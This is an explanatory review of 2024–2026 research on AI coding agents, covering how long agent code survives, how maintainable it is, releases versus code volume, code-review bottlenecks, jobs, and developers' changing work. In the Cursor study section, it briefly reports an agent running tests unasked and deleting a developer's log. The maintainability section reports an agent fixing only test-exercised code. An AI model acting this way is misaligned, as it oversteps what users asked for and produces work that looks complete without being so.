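Other researchers have measured how long lines of code survive before anyone alters them, and have variously reported that agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, investigated why these findings differ. They took 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways, varying decisions such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests and how to recognise a moved line.

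Code from agents that developers supervise to some degree, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the direction of this result hardly changed with the method of analysis. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers altered Devin's code significantly sooner than human code. But one commit can rewrite thousands of lines in a project, and those lines are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. When the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed the difference, no more than they found after shuffling the labels at random.

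The reasons for code changes are also hard to establish. Many researchers classify commits by keywords in their descriptions, counting a commit that contains "fix" as a bug fix. But a developer who writes "fix layout for the new checkout page" may be adding a feature. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword-based classifications matched human judgments poorly, while those made by language models matched them about as well as two people's judgments matched each other. Developers appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code only when commits were classified by keyword.

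People made most of the changes to agents' code, whichever method was used. This supports the finding of Sawada and colleagues and means a company can't assume its agents will maintain the code they write.

### Building on an agent's changes

Researchers can test maintainability more directly by asking someone to extend the code, as Borg and colleagues did with the assistants of 2024. In more recent tests, an agent attempts a second task in a project where either a person or an agent made the first change, and researchers compare its success rates in the two cases.

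*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports such tests with four leading models on four programming benchmarks. Building on an agent's change lowered the success rate more often than building on a person's, but the effect varied by model and type of task. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of a problem in the agents' changes was that they subtly altered how the program behaved. Complexity scores and warnings like those in the Cursor study may therefore miss part of what makes code hard to extend.

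*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case from a program that reads schedules for automatic tasks. A developer and an agent had each made an earlier change that passed all the tests. The agent was then asked to let users end a range of weekdays with "sun". It succeeded when it started from the developer's version, but when it started from its own, 8 of 10 tests failed because code elsewhere in the program used undefined names. In its earlier change, the agent had fixed only the code that the tests exercised, while the developer had fixed the problem throughout the program.

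A company that judged the two original changes by their tests would have rated them equal, and a 30-day search for fixes might have found nothing wrong with either. But these experiments measure how well agents, rather than people, work with inherited code. A person reading the whole file might have noticed and corrected the undefined names in a minute, or spent an afternoon on them.

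## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Customers don't benefit from a merged change until it is released. Most studies of AI coding tools don't measure releases, because commits and pull requests are much easier to count than finished software. Two large studies from 2026 do, one using public GitHub activity and the other using companies' internal records. In both, agents increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work. The researchers attribute this difference to the human work that comes after coding, especially code review. That explanation is plausible, but harder to establish than the difference itself.

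### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 or an agent in 2025. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. If a developer adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025, her match opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. People tend to try new tools when they are busy, so it helps to choose matches who were also in the middle of some work. Going back a year helps because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

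For each week, the effect is:

effect = (adopter's output ÷ her average before adoption) − (match's output ÷ his average before the matching date)

If a developer goes from 5 commits a week to 12 while her match goes from 5 to 6, she makes 2.4 times as many commits as before and her match makes 1.2 times as many. The effect is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, or 120%. The table gives average effects for weeks 21 to 30, after the initial period of experimentation.

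| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no separate estimate | +30% |

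The last column adds up the effects of the three generations of tools. The cumulative rise in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. The cumulative rise in releases is only 30%, a sixth of the rise in commits. Autonomous agents have no entry for releases because they couldn't publish releases themselves. If they helped their users publish more, that effect is counted under interactive agents.

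Agents often write more lines of code than a job needs, which can explain some of the drop at the top of the table but not why commits rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that developers were splitting the same work into smaller commits, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

To check whether busy periods could have produced the gains, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages programs to run on any computer. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so 23% is a cautious upper limit on how much a busy period might add. That is far below the 109% gain for interactive agents but closer to the 36% gain for autocomplete.

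### Who counts in the release figure

The 180% and 30% figures describe partly different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published at least one in the weeks before adoption. Of the 17,346 developers who adopted Claude Code, 2,800 had done so. These developers may gain less from AI at every stage than the average adopter, which would make the drop from 180% to 30% look steeper than it would be for any one group. The calculation also leaves out everyone who published a first release after getting an agent, and those people could have gained the most.

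The average release figure also combines very different results for different products. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code (interval about 17% to 41%) and by 0.2% among those who adopted Codex (about −8% to 9%). This gap may reflect differences between the products, between the developers who chose them, or both.

Each developer's percentage change counts equally, however much she produces. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 40 to 44, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 14% more commits. The 180% figure therefore describes the change for a typical adopter, and total work probably rose by less.

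These findings cover only public projects, while companies keep most of their products private. Many firms also update a website several times a day without ever publishing a numbered release on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues had some access to Microsoft's internal data, which showed that the study's public records identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025. For the people identified, the records captured 73% of their use of the agent. That is reassuring about the developers in the study but provides little information about the other three-quarters of users.

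The volume of work has also grown since March 2026, when these records end. Agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub that month and more than 40% in September, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

### New apps and their users

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people download software. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, then about 100,000 a month by April 2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

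Total use of new apps did not grow with the number released. The combined ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat on Apple's store and Google Play and fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling before agents arrived. A growing share of new apps had almost no audience. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

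Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not brought users much benefit, even by better matching what they want. The figures don't quite establish that. If the number of new Apple apps doubled from 45,000 to 90,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 9,450 to 12,600. A few thousand small apps that suit their users well could be worth having even if total ratings stayed the same, because people who switch to a better app may not leave more ratings.

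There is stronger evidence that agents did not produce a wave of popular new software, at least in their first year or so. Many of the extra apps may be poor. A good app released among 100,000 others may also go unnoticed, because people have limited time for apps and find most of them through search rankings and recommendations. The data can't separate these explanations. They also leave out software that companies write for their own staff, which can be useful without being downloaded from a store.

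### A model of the shrinking gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by treating software production as a chain of stages. At each stage, people combine what they receive from the stage before with their own effort. To turn a set of commits into a pull request, for instance, someone has to check that the pieces work together and explain what they do. Suppose a tool increases output at one stage by a factor A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by the factor:

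growth at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If the tool doubles the amount of code, A is 2. θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the next stage depends on the material it receives rather than on people's effort at that stage. With θ = 0.5, a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. When σ is close to 0, code and effort are needed in nearly fixed proportions, as when a colleague must read every change. When σ is above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of effort. The formula uses ρ (rho), which is σ rewritten in a different form.

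The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the code gives:

[0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

So doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by only 21%. As the amount of code grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and output approaches a maximum of 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26 times its original level, a 26% increase. The first doubling provides most of that increase.

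The value of θ that best fits the autocomplete results is 0.75, which lets more of the gain through at each stage. Doubling the code then raises output at the next stage by 43%, and unlimited code raises it by 59%. But releases are five stages away from lines of code, and the gain shrinks at each stage, so even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, from which the model predicts a 9% rise in releases, close to the observed 10%. According to the model, autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from a tool that only writes code. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must have helped with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, where the effect of interactive agents was about three times what the model predicts for a tool that only writes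 code.

They also call their model "highly stylized" and warn against treating it as the true production process. They fitted two numbers to five results for a single tool and assumed that both are the same at every stage. The good fit means that a shortage of human effort could produce a decline of this shape, but other causes could too. If half of the extra commits were experiments that nobody meant to publish, the gains would be smaller at later stages even if reviewers had time to spare.

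### When effort at the next stage changes

The formula assumes that people at later stages work as much, and as effectively, as before. Firms can change that. Let E be the factor by which effective effort at the next stage changes, combining the hours people spend with how much they get done in an hour. The same model then gives:

growth at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The table uses twice as much code, with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 as before.

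| Effective effort at the next stage | Change in that stage's output |
|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | −1% |
| Stays the same | +21% |
| Rises by 20% | +42% |
| Doubles | +100% |

A firm that gets 20% more reviewing done doubles its gain, from 21% to 42%. It might do this by asking developers to write less and review more, which would reduce the amount of code written only slightly if agents are doing much of the writing. It might also have agents produce short, well-explained changes that a colleague can check quickly.

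If AI-written code is harder to check, so that an hour of reviewing achieves 20% less, doubling the amount of code leaves the team slightly worse off than without AI (first row).

If software could do all the reviewing, human effort would no longer limit that stage, and the bottleneck would move to the next stage that still needs people, such as deciding what to build. Partial automation helps less, because someone still has to check the AI reviewer's conclusions. Anthropic goes further by letting a classifier decide which changes need human approval, so people don't have to approve every change.

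### Records from inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines private software, which is missing from GitHub's public records. Its data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and issues in Jira, a task management system. A Jira issue normally counts as resolved once the work is in use, so resolved issues are a closer measure of finished software than merged pull requests.

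The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton ran a difference-in-differences analysis with firms that adopted later or not at all as the control group. They argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks and legal approval take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. But a firm in a hurry to expand might also rush legal approval, and the estimate would then include some growth that would have happened without the tools.

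After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Completed epics, which are larger pieces of work such as a whole feature, did not rise significantly either. A count of issues would miss some of the gain if issues had become bigger, so the researchers trained a program to predict how long each one would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. The older assistants raised code output only a little, and resolved issues did not rise significantly after firms adopted them.

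In November, Chen and Stratton revised the study, adding five months of data. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results. The table's August figures for review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI.

| After a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
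|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. It isn't clear why the estimate rose, because agents improved during the extra five months and firms had more time to adapt to them, but the set of firms also changed. In the November figures, the rise in resolved issues is a little over a third of the rise in pull requests, so the popular summary of the August version, that agents produce more code but no more software, is out of date.

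That is a larger share than on GitHub, where releases rose a fifth as much as pull requests. However, a company that resolves more issues may put more of them into each release rather than release more often.

### Jobs

Even if AI adds little to firms' output, they might use it to produce the same amount with fewer developers. Chen and Stratton found no sign of this in the August data. Agents had no detectable effect on a firm's total employment, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so agents could still have cut the number of engineers at a firm by a tenth.

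A small total effect could also be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that when each person gets more done, a firm needs fewer people to produce the same amount of software, but it needs more people if it decides to produce more software. The study separates the effect of adopting AI from firms' reasons for adopting it by using the dates of their contract reviews, which the firms had set before Copilot existed.

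### The case for a review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the small rise in finished work to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and according to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. Pull requests did not become significantly larger, so reviewers seem to have found more to correct in each one. This matches the first row of the earlier table, where each hour of effort achieves less.

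Firms responded by moving effort towards review. In the November version, the researchers estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Firms can't expand review just by giving it to whoever is free, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. One junior engineer told the researchers that a single senior colleague had to approve every change on the project and could look at the junior's work only about once a week.

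But longer review times don't prove that review limits output. A team might merge 40 pull requests a month, with time to review 50, and then open 60 a month with agents. If reviewers can still handle only 50, the team merges 25% more instead of 50% more, and the backlog grows by ten pull requests a month. If reviewers find time for all 60 but each pull request waits three days instead of two, review time rises by half and the team still merges 50% more a month.

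Some of the measured increase in review time looks like waiting. According to Woodruff, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5% longer. There were also 35.7% more pull requests, so if all the extra review time were work, total review work would have risen by 115% (1.357 × 1.585 ≈ 2.15). Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by only 43.4%, so during much of the longer review, the author or reviewer was probably doing something else.

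Estimates of review time also vary widely. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from teams whose review time rose by 441%. A few pull requests left untouched for three months can greatly affect an average like this, so it is a poor measure of how much work reviewers are doing.

### Firms where more changes got through

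Review doesn't seem to set a firm limit on output, because merged pull requests have already been through review and their number has risen. At Microsoft it rose by 24% after the company introduced command-line agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports a larger rise at the company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output. Developers there merged about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew until they were merging about 1.5 times as many as before. A doubling took about nine months of use. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, so other differences between them may account for part of the gain.

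Reviewers at that company each handled about twice as many pull requests, partly by reviewing less thoroughly. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Review therefore limits output only as long as a firm insists on a certain standard for it.

The firms in Chen and Stratton's study seem to have maintained their standards, as the study found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff had argued that most teams were approving AI-written code with little review, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. He suggests that reviewers are catching poor changes before customers see them. He also notes that firms that pay for an analytics service may be better run than most, and that the study counted bug reports but had no data on outages.

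*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' pull requests in public projects were merged several times faster than people's. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Review was becoming more of a constraint on these projects, mostly because developers were reviewing more of the agents' pull requests.

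Even that finding depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who looked at an agent's pull request was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also found that developers who write about the subject disagree about whether review is a bottleneck.

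### Other reasons for the gap

Low-value code would produce much the same pattern as a shortage of reviewers. Developers with AI make prototypes they would once have skipped, and they never intend to release most of them. The app store data fit this explanation well. Chen and Stratton's results fit it less well, because pull requests rose by 35.7% and developers don't usually submit throwaway prototypes to colleagues for review. But some of the extra pull requests could be minor improvements that don't correspond to any Jira issue.

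Firms may also have changed their review rules. The junior engineer whose senior colleague approved everything said the company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A rule like this lengthens reviews even if the average code change is no worse than before. Better code wouldn't remove this bottleneck until the firm relaxed the rule.

Output also depends on demand inside the firm, because developers can't resolve more issues than other people give them. If managers and designers plan 50 pieces of work a month, agents won't raise the number completed to 70. Jellyfish lists requirements gathering, design and coordination between teams among the possible limits, though it has a commercial interest because it sells tools for finding where work gets stuck. It also suggests that developers spend some of the time they save on testing and tidying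 up old code, which could be valuable even if it adds no features.

Finally, the extra code may take time to become released software. On GitHub, releases rose gradually after developers adopted interactive agents, whereas commits jumped at once. The company that aimed to double its merged pull requests did so ten months after setting the target. Chen and Stratton's estimate for resolved issues rose when their data covered five more months, as expected if firms need time to turn code into finished work, though better agents would also have raised it.

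The best test would be to give randomly chosen teams more review capacity and see whether they finish more work. If low demand or low-value code is the limit, extra reviewers would shorten the queue but change little else. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, instead uses its *Survey Questions* to ask people how often they have used AI in various ways over the past three months and what impact it has had. Their answers can show where developers feel held up, but the early-2025 METR trial is a reason not to rely on them for the size of an effect.

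Automated review might come close to providing the missing test. Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had tried AI review tools, but according to Pipeline Mag the tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests. In their simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues to improve at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Both figures depend on the assumption that review is what limits output. If customers or managers don't want four times as much software, faster review won't lead firms to produce it.

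## How the working day changes

Firms' records show that when agents write more of the code, developers put some of the time they used to spend coding into longer reviews, but these records miss much of the working day. For example, a log includes the comment a developer left on a pull request but not the time she spent reading before she wrote it. Researchers have therefore also filmed developers at work and asked them what they do.

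### Checking what autocomplete suggests

Autocomplete gave developers the new task of reading code they had not written and deciding whether to keep it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues observed 21 programmers using Copilot. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), these programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code.

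These figures are a reason to distrust acceptance rates, the share of suggestions that developers keep. If a programmer reads ten suggestions for ten seconds each and accepts three, her 30% acceptance rate doesn't account for the 70 seconds she spent reading the ones she rejected.

All 21 programmers had Copilot, so the study can't show what the checking replaced. Without the tool, they might have spent that time looking up examples on the web. The 22% is higher than the 9% that developers in METR's early-2025 trial spent checking and cleaning up AI output, but the two studies used different tasks and labels.

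### Free Copilot for open-source maintainers

Maintainers, who run open-source projects, write code, answer bug reports, review outsiders' changes and plan releases, though many would rather write code. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when GitHub gave some maintainers Copilot for free. Two of the five researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft.

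When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub ranked popular projects by a secret formula and offered free access to the maintainers of those above a cut-off. Projects just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it. Maintainers couldn't aim for the cut-off because they didn't know the formula, and they learned whether they qualified only when they applied. Free access was therefore close to random near the cut-off, which makes the programme a natural experiment. Comparing all maintainers above the cut-off with all those below it would be misleading, because maintainers of very popular projects have more bug reports to deal with.

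The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity:

share of activity = a + b × (1 if eligible, 0 if not) + c × rank + d × (rank × eligible) + error

Rank is a project's distance from the cut-off, and the analysis covers 100 places on either side. The terms with c and d allow activity to change gradually with rank, while b is the sudden jump at the cut-off. For example, if maintainers' coding share rises gradually to 44% as projects approach the cut-off from below and is 49% just above it, b is 5 percentage points.

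The table shows the result. The levels follow from the published percentage changes, and the last row from subtraction.

| Share of a maintainer's logged activity | Just below the cut-off | Just above, with free access | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 44% | 49% | +5.4 |
| Project management | 40% | 30% | −10.0 |
| Everything else | 16% | 21% | +4.6 |

Coding here includes uploading commits and opening pull requests. Project management includes handling issues and reviewing other people's changes.

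Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* describes these as shares of developers' time, but the study counted actions rather than hours. Closing an issue with one click counts as much as a two-hour review. If Copilot led a maintainer to upload her work in smaller pieces, coding's share of her actions would rise even if she spent no more time on code. The researchers found similar results when they used the number of actions instead of shares, so the change is not just a result of using percentages.

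Maintainers with free access also worked more on their own. They uploaded more code directly, asked for fewer reviews, and were active in projects with about 17 fewer other people, compared with the usual 22. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, told Eastwood that this was a "retreat away from teamwork". But the 79% drop is in the size of the groups around a maintainer, which doesn't show how much the maintainer talked to them. Someone who leaves a project with 22 contributors for one with five may work more closely with all five.

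Copilot alone seems unlikely to have produced effects this large. Free access raised the proportion of maintainers near the cut-off who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points, from roughly 10% to 16%. Even if all these extra users had previously done nothing but project management and then gave it up completely, project management's average share would have fallen by only about 6 points, whereas the study found a fall of 10. People who would have paid for Copilot anyway may have used it more when it was free, and a colleague's use may have affected some who never tried it, but these effects would have to be very large to explain the difference.

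Hoffmann and colleagues found no sign that anyone had manipulated the ranking, and their result held up under several other methods. But something else may have differed at the cut-off, or the straight lines in the model may have fitted the data badly near it. A modest shift from project management towards coding is plausible, but a 25% cut in project management is too large to be a believable effect of 6 extra users in every 100.

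### More contributions and more discussion

Other studies of open-source projects found that Copilot increased coordination work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) compared 4,491 projects whose developers used Copilot with 3,146 whose developers didn't, from January 2021 to December 2022. GitHub supplied the monthly share of each project's developers who used Copilot. The researchers used the first group's earlier records and the second group's records to predict what the first group would have done without Copilot.

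Projects with Copilot merged 5.9% more pull requests than predicted. More people contributed (3.4%), and each contributed slightly more (2.1%). But the average pull request took 8% longer to merge and drew 6.5% more comments. Together, the extra pull requests and the extra comments on each imply a rise of about 13% in total discussion:

1.059 × 1.065 ≈ 1.13

Discussion therefore grew about twice as fast as contributions. The projects were still faster, merging 4.1% more pull requests within three days of submission. The 8% figure measures elapsed time rather than work.

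Core developers, who decide what enters a project, completed more reviews after their projects started using Copilot. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) likewise estimates that each core contributor had about 10 more pull requests a year to review, and describes maintainers moving from writing code to reviewing it. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, found that maintainers with free access to Copilot reviewed less.

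Both findings can be right, because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose a maintainer spends 10 hours a week on reviews before Copilot exists. Outsiders then start using it and send her more changes, which adds 3 hours. Using Copilot herself saves her 2 hours, so she now spends 11. A similar maintainer without Copilot gets the same extra changes and spends 13. Comparing the two maintainers, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, shows that Copilot cut her reviewing by 2 hours. Comparing her project before and after Copilot, which is closer to what Song and colleagues did, shows that it added an hour.

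The projects also differ. Song and colleagues studied mostly projects with three or more developers, and included only months in which a project received at least one contribution that was later merged. A maintainer who starts a new project alone has less to coordinate, but that project wouldn't be in their data.

Outsiders' use of AI can become a serious burden for the people who maintain a software project. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) gives the example of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because its maintainers were spending so much time on poor AI-generated reports.

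### Handing over a task or splitting it

A developer using an agent has to decide how much work to give it at once. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent in early 2025 on open-source projects they had already contributed to. During a video call of about an hour, each developer chose an open issue and talked aloud while working on it. Only three had used Cursor before. They attempted 33 issues, dropped four for outside reasons, and solved 16 of the remaining 29 to their own satisfaction.

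Some developers gave the agent the whole issue. For the faulty discount codes, that would mean pasting in the customer's complaint and asking for a fix. Others split the work. They might ask the agent to find where the shop compares codes, then to change the comparison, then to write a test, checking each step before going on. Developers solved 38% of the issues they handed over whole and 83% of those they split.

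Splitting an issue into parts took developers more effort than handing it all to the agent. Those who split issues wrote an average of 11 prompts per issue, compared with 7 for those who handed over everything, and they more often read the existing code themselves. However, when a large handover failed, the developer had to work out what the agent had done and why before correcting it.

The developers chose their own approach, so the gap between 38% and 83% doesn't show how much splitting the work helped. One developer trusted the agent with self-contained issues but said they had to steer it through ones that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, they handed over the easier issues whole, and the comparison understates the value of splitting. But the developers who split the work may have known their projects better, which would make splitting look more useful than it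 was.

Developers succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some code by hand, and on 5 of the 15 where they wrote none. This result is even harder to interpret. Writing code may have helped, or developers may have written code mostly when the agent had nearly solved the issue and only a few lines remained.

Cursor let the developers do other things while its agent worked, but after 84% of prompts they watched the agent's steps as they happened. They also inspected the changes after most responses that changed code, and they tested or debugged by hand on 21 of the 33 issues. When they wrote code by hand, they were usually editing the agent's code.

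Developers had reason to watch the agent. One edited the code while the agent was running, and the agent duplicated part of the fix. Another was reading a log of test results when the agent ran new tests unasked and deleted the log. Kumar and colleagues did not analyse how long each activity took, because talking aloud slows people down, so their study of an early agent doesn't show what share of the day developers spent watching it.

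*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and accepting the code it produces after reading little or none of it. The developers valued agents for getting more done, but they kept control of the design and used their expertise to direct the agent and check its work.

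### Who should do what, in 2026

By August and September 2026, developers were willing to hand over more work to agents. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 171 people who used agents at least monthly, asking who should do each of 19 kinds of work. The table covers six of these kinds of work.

| Who should do it? | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
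|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Write and improve prompts | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Split work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Write code and check it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Build throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

These developers now see writing code as mostly the agent's job, but they still see the final decision as theirs. Developers in the Microsoft sessions also saw splitting up work as their own job, as did four well-known early adopters whose 2025 writings Ververs and colleagues analysed. A year later, more respondents would give that task to the agent than keep it. The researchers attribute the change to agents' better planning.

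These are opinions about who should do the work, so they can't be converted into hours. A developer who keeps only the decision to ship may still spend most of her afternoon on it. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and most respondents who named a country worked in Germany. Respondents from Germany and elsewhere gave similar answers, but people who answer a survey about agents are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most.

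### Waiting, and what fills it

Watching every step makes sense if the agent takes a minute, but less sense if it takes fifteen. When Microsoft introduced command-line agents in early 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed people who had attended an internal training day on the tools and received 609 responses to open-ended questions about how their work had changed.

One senior engineer wrote that a coding assignment often needed 5 to 10 prompts to clarify and several more to deal with errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the clarifying rounds alone would take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. If each round needed three minutes of the engineer's attention, ten rounds would take half an hour of it, spread across the morning. The engineer didn't mind the delay, because it left time to review pull requests, read design documents or go to meetings.

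Others described working on several things at once, such as updating documentation while agents built prototypes and tools for the team. Agents are more useful to people who have other work they can do in ten-minute pieces. Someone whose remaining work is one hard design problem may get little done in ten minutes, and switching between tasks also takes mental effort.

The comments help explain how an engineer might come to merge more pull requests, but they don't show how common any of this is. The respondents had chosen to attend a day of demonstrations. One question was what they did with the time they had saved, which assumes they had saved some. One researcher then picked out themes and representative quotations, and the study doesn't report how many people made each point.

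### Work that developers once skipped or left to others

Several engineers at Microsoft said they now did things they would never have attempted otherwise. One had split a huge test project into five files. Anthropic found the same among its own staff when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This work included small repairs, nice-to-have dashboards, and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Staff also reported working outside their specialities and asking Claude questions they used to ask colleagues.

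The 27% relies on guesses by Anthropic's staff about what they would have done without the tool, which their company sells and which they know unusually well. But developers were already moving into unfamiliar work with autocomplete. Maintainers with free Copilot were active in about 15 more projects that were new to them, and their exposure to new programming languages was about 22% higher, though the doubts about the size of the other effects at that cut-off apply here too. *Coding beyond your training* (Quispe, 2026) examines the same question for agents by studying Claude Code and the range of technologies developers use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list it among studies that infer AI use from indirect signs and find large early gains that fade within months.

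"Time saved" is hard to define when developers use AI tools for work they would otherwise have skipped, like the prototypes in the earlier example. If a developer spends three hours building a dashboard with AI that she wouldn't have built without it, she has saved no time, even if it would have taken her fifteen hours by hand.

The problem gets worse when developers take on work that a colleague used to do. Suppose the developer who fixed the discount codes normally works on the shop's servers, and the fix also needs a change to the checkout page. Before she had an AI agent, she would have asked the colleague who looks after that page. He would have spent an hour on it, but not until Thursday. Now she does it herself with the agent in two hours. Without AI, she would have needed 20 hours to learn enough to do it.

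| What is compared | Without the agent | With the agent | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her time, if she had to do it herself | 20 hours | 2 hours | 18 hours saved |
| Her time, as the work was really divided | 0 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours lost |
| The team's time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour lost |
| The customer's wait | until Thursday | the same day | days saved |

A survey of how long each task would have taken without AI would capture the first row, and a log of her hours would capture the second. The team spent more labour but served the customer sooner, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how much the delay mattered. It also depends on what the colleague knows. If he would have noticed that the change breaks the page on older phones, the work may need more than the two hours.

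A trial that randomised which tasks could use AI would also miss the checkout change, because the developer had always passed such work on to others and would never have listed it as planned work. To capture it, researchers would have to randomise whole teams and measure what they deliver.

### Two very large rewrites

The most dramatic examples of work that people once avoided are rewrites, in which a team replaces a large program with a new version in another programming language. Rewrites are slow, and customers see little benefit in the meantime, so companies usually put them off.

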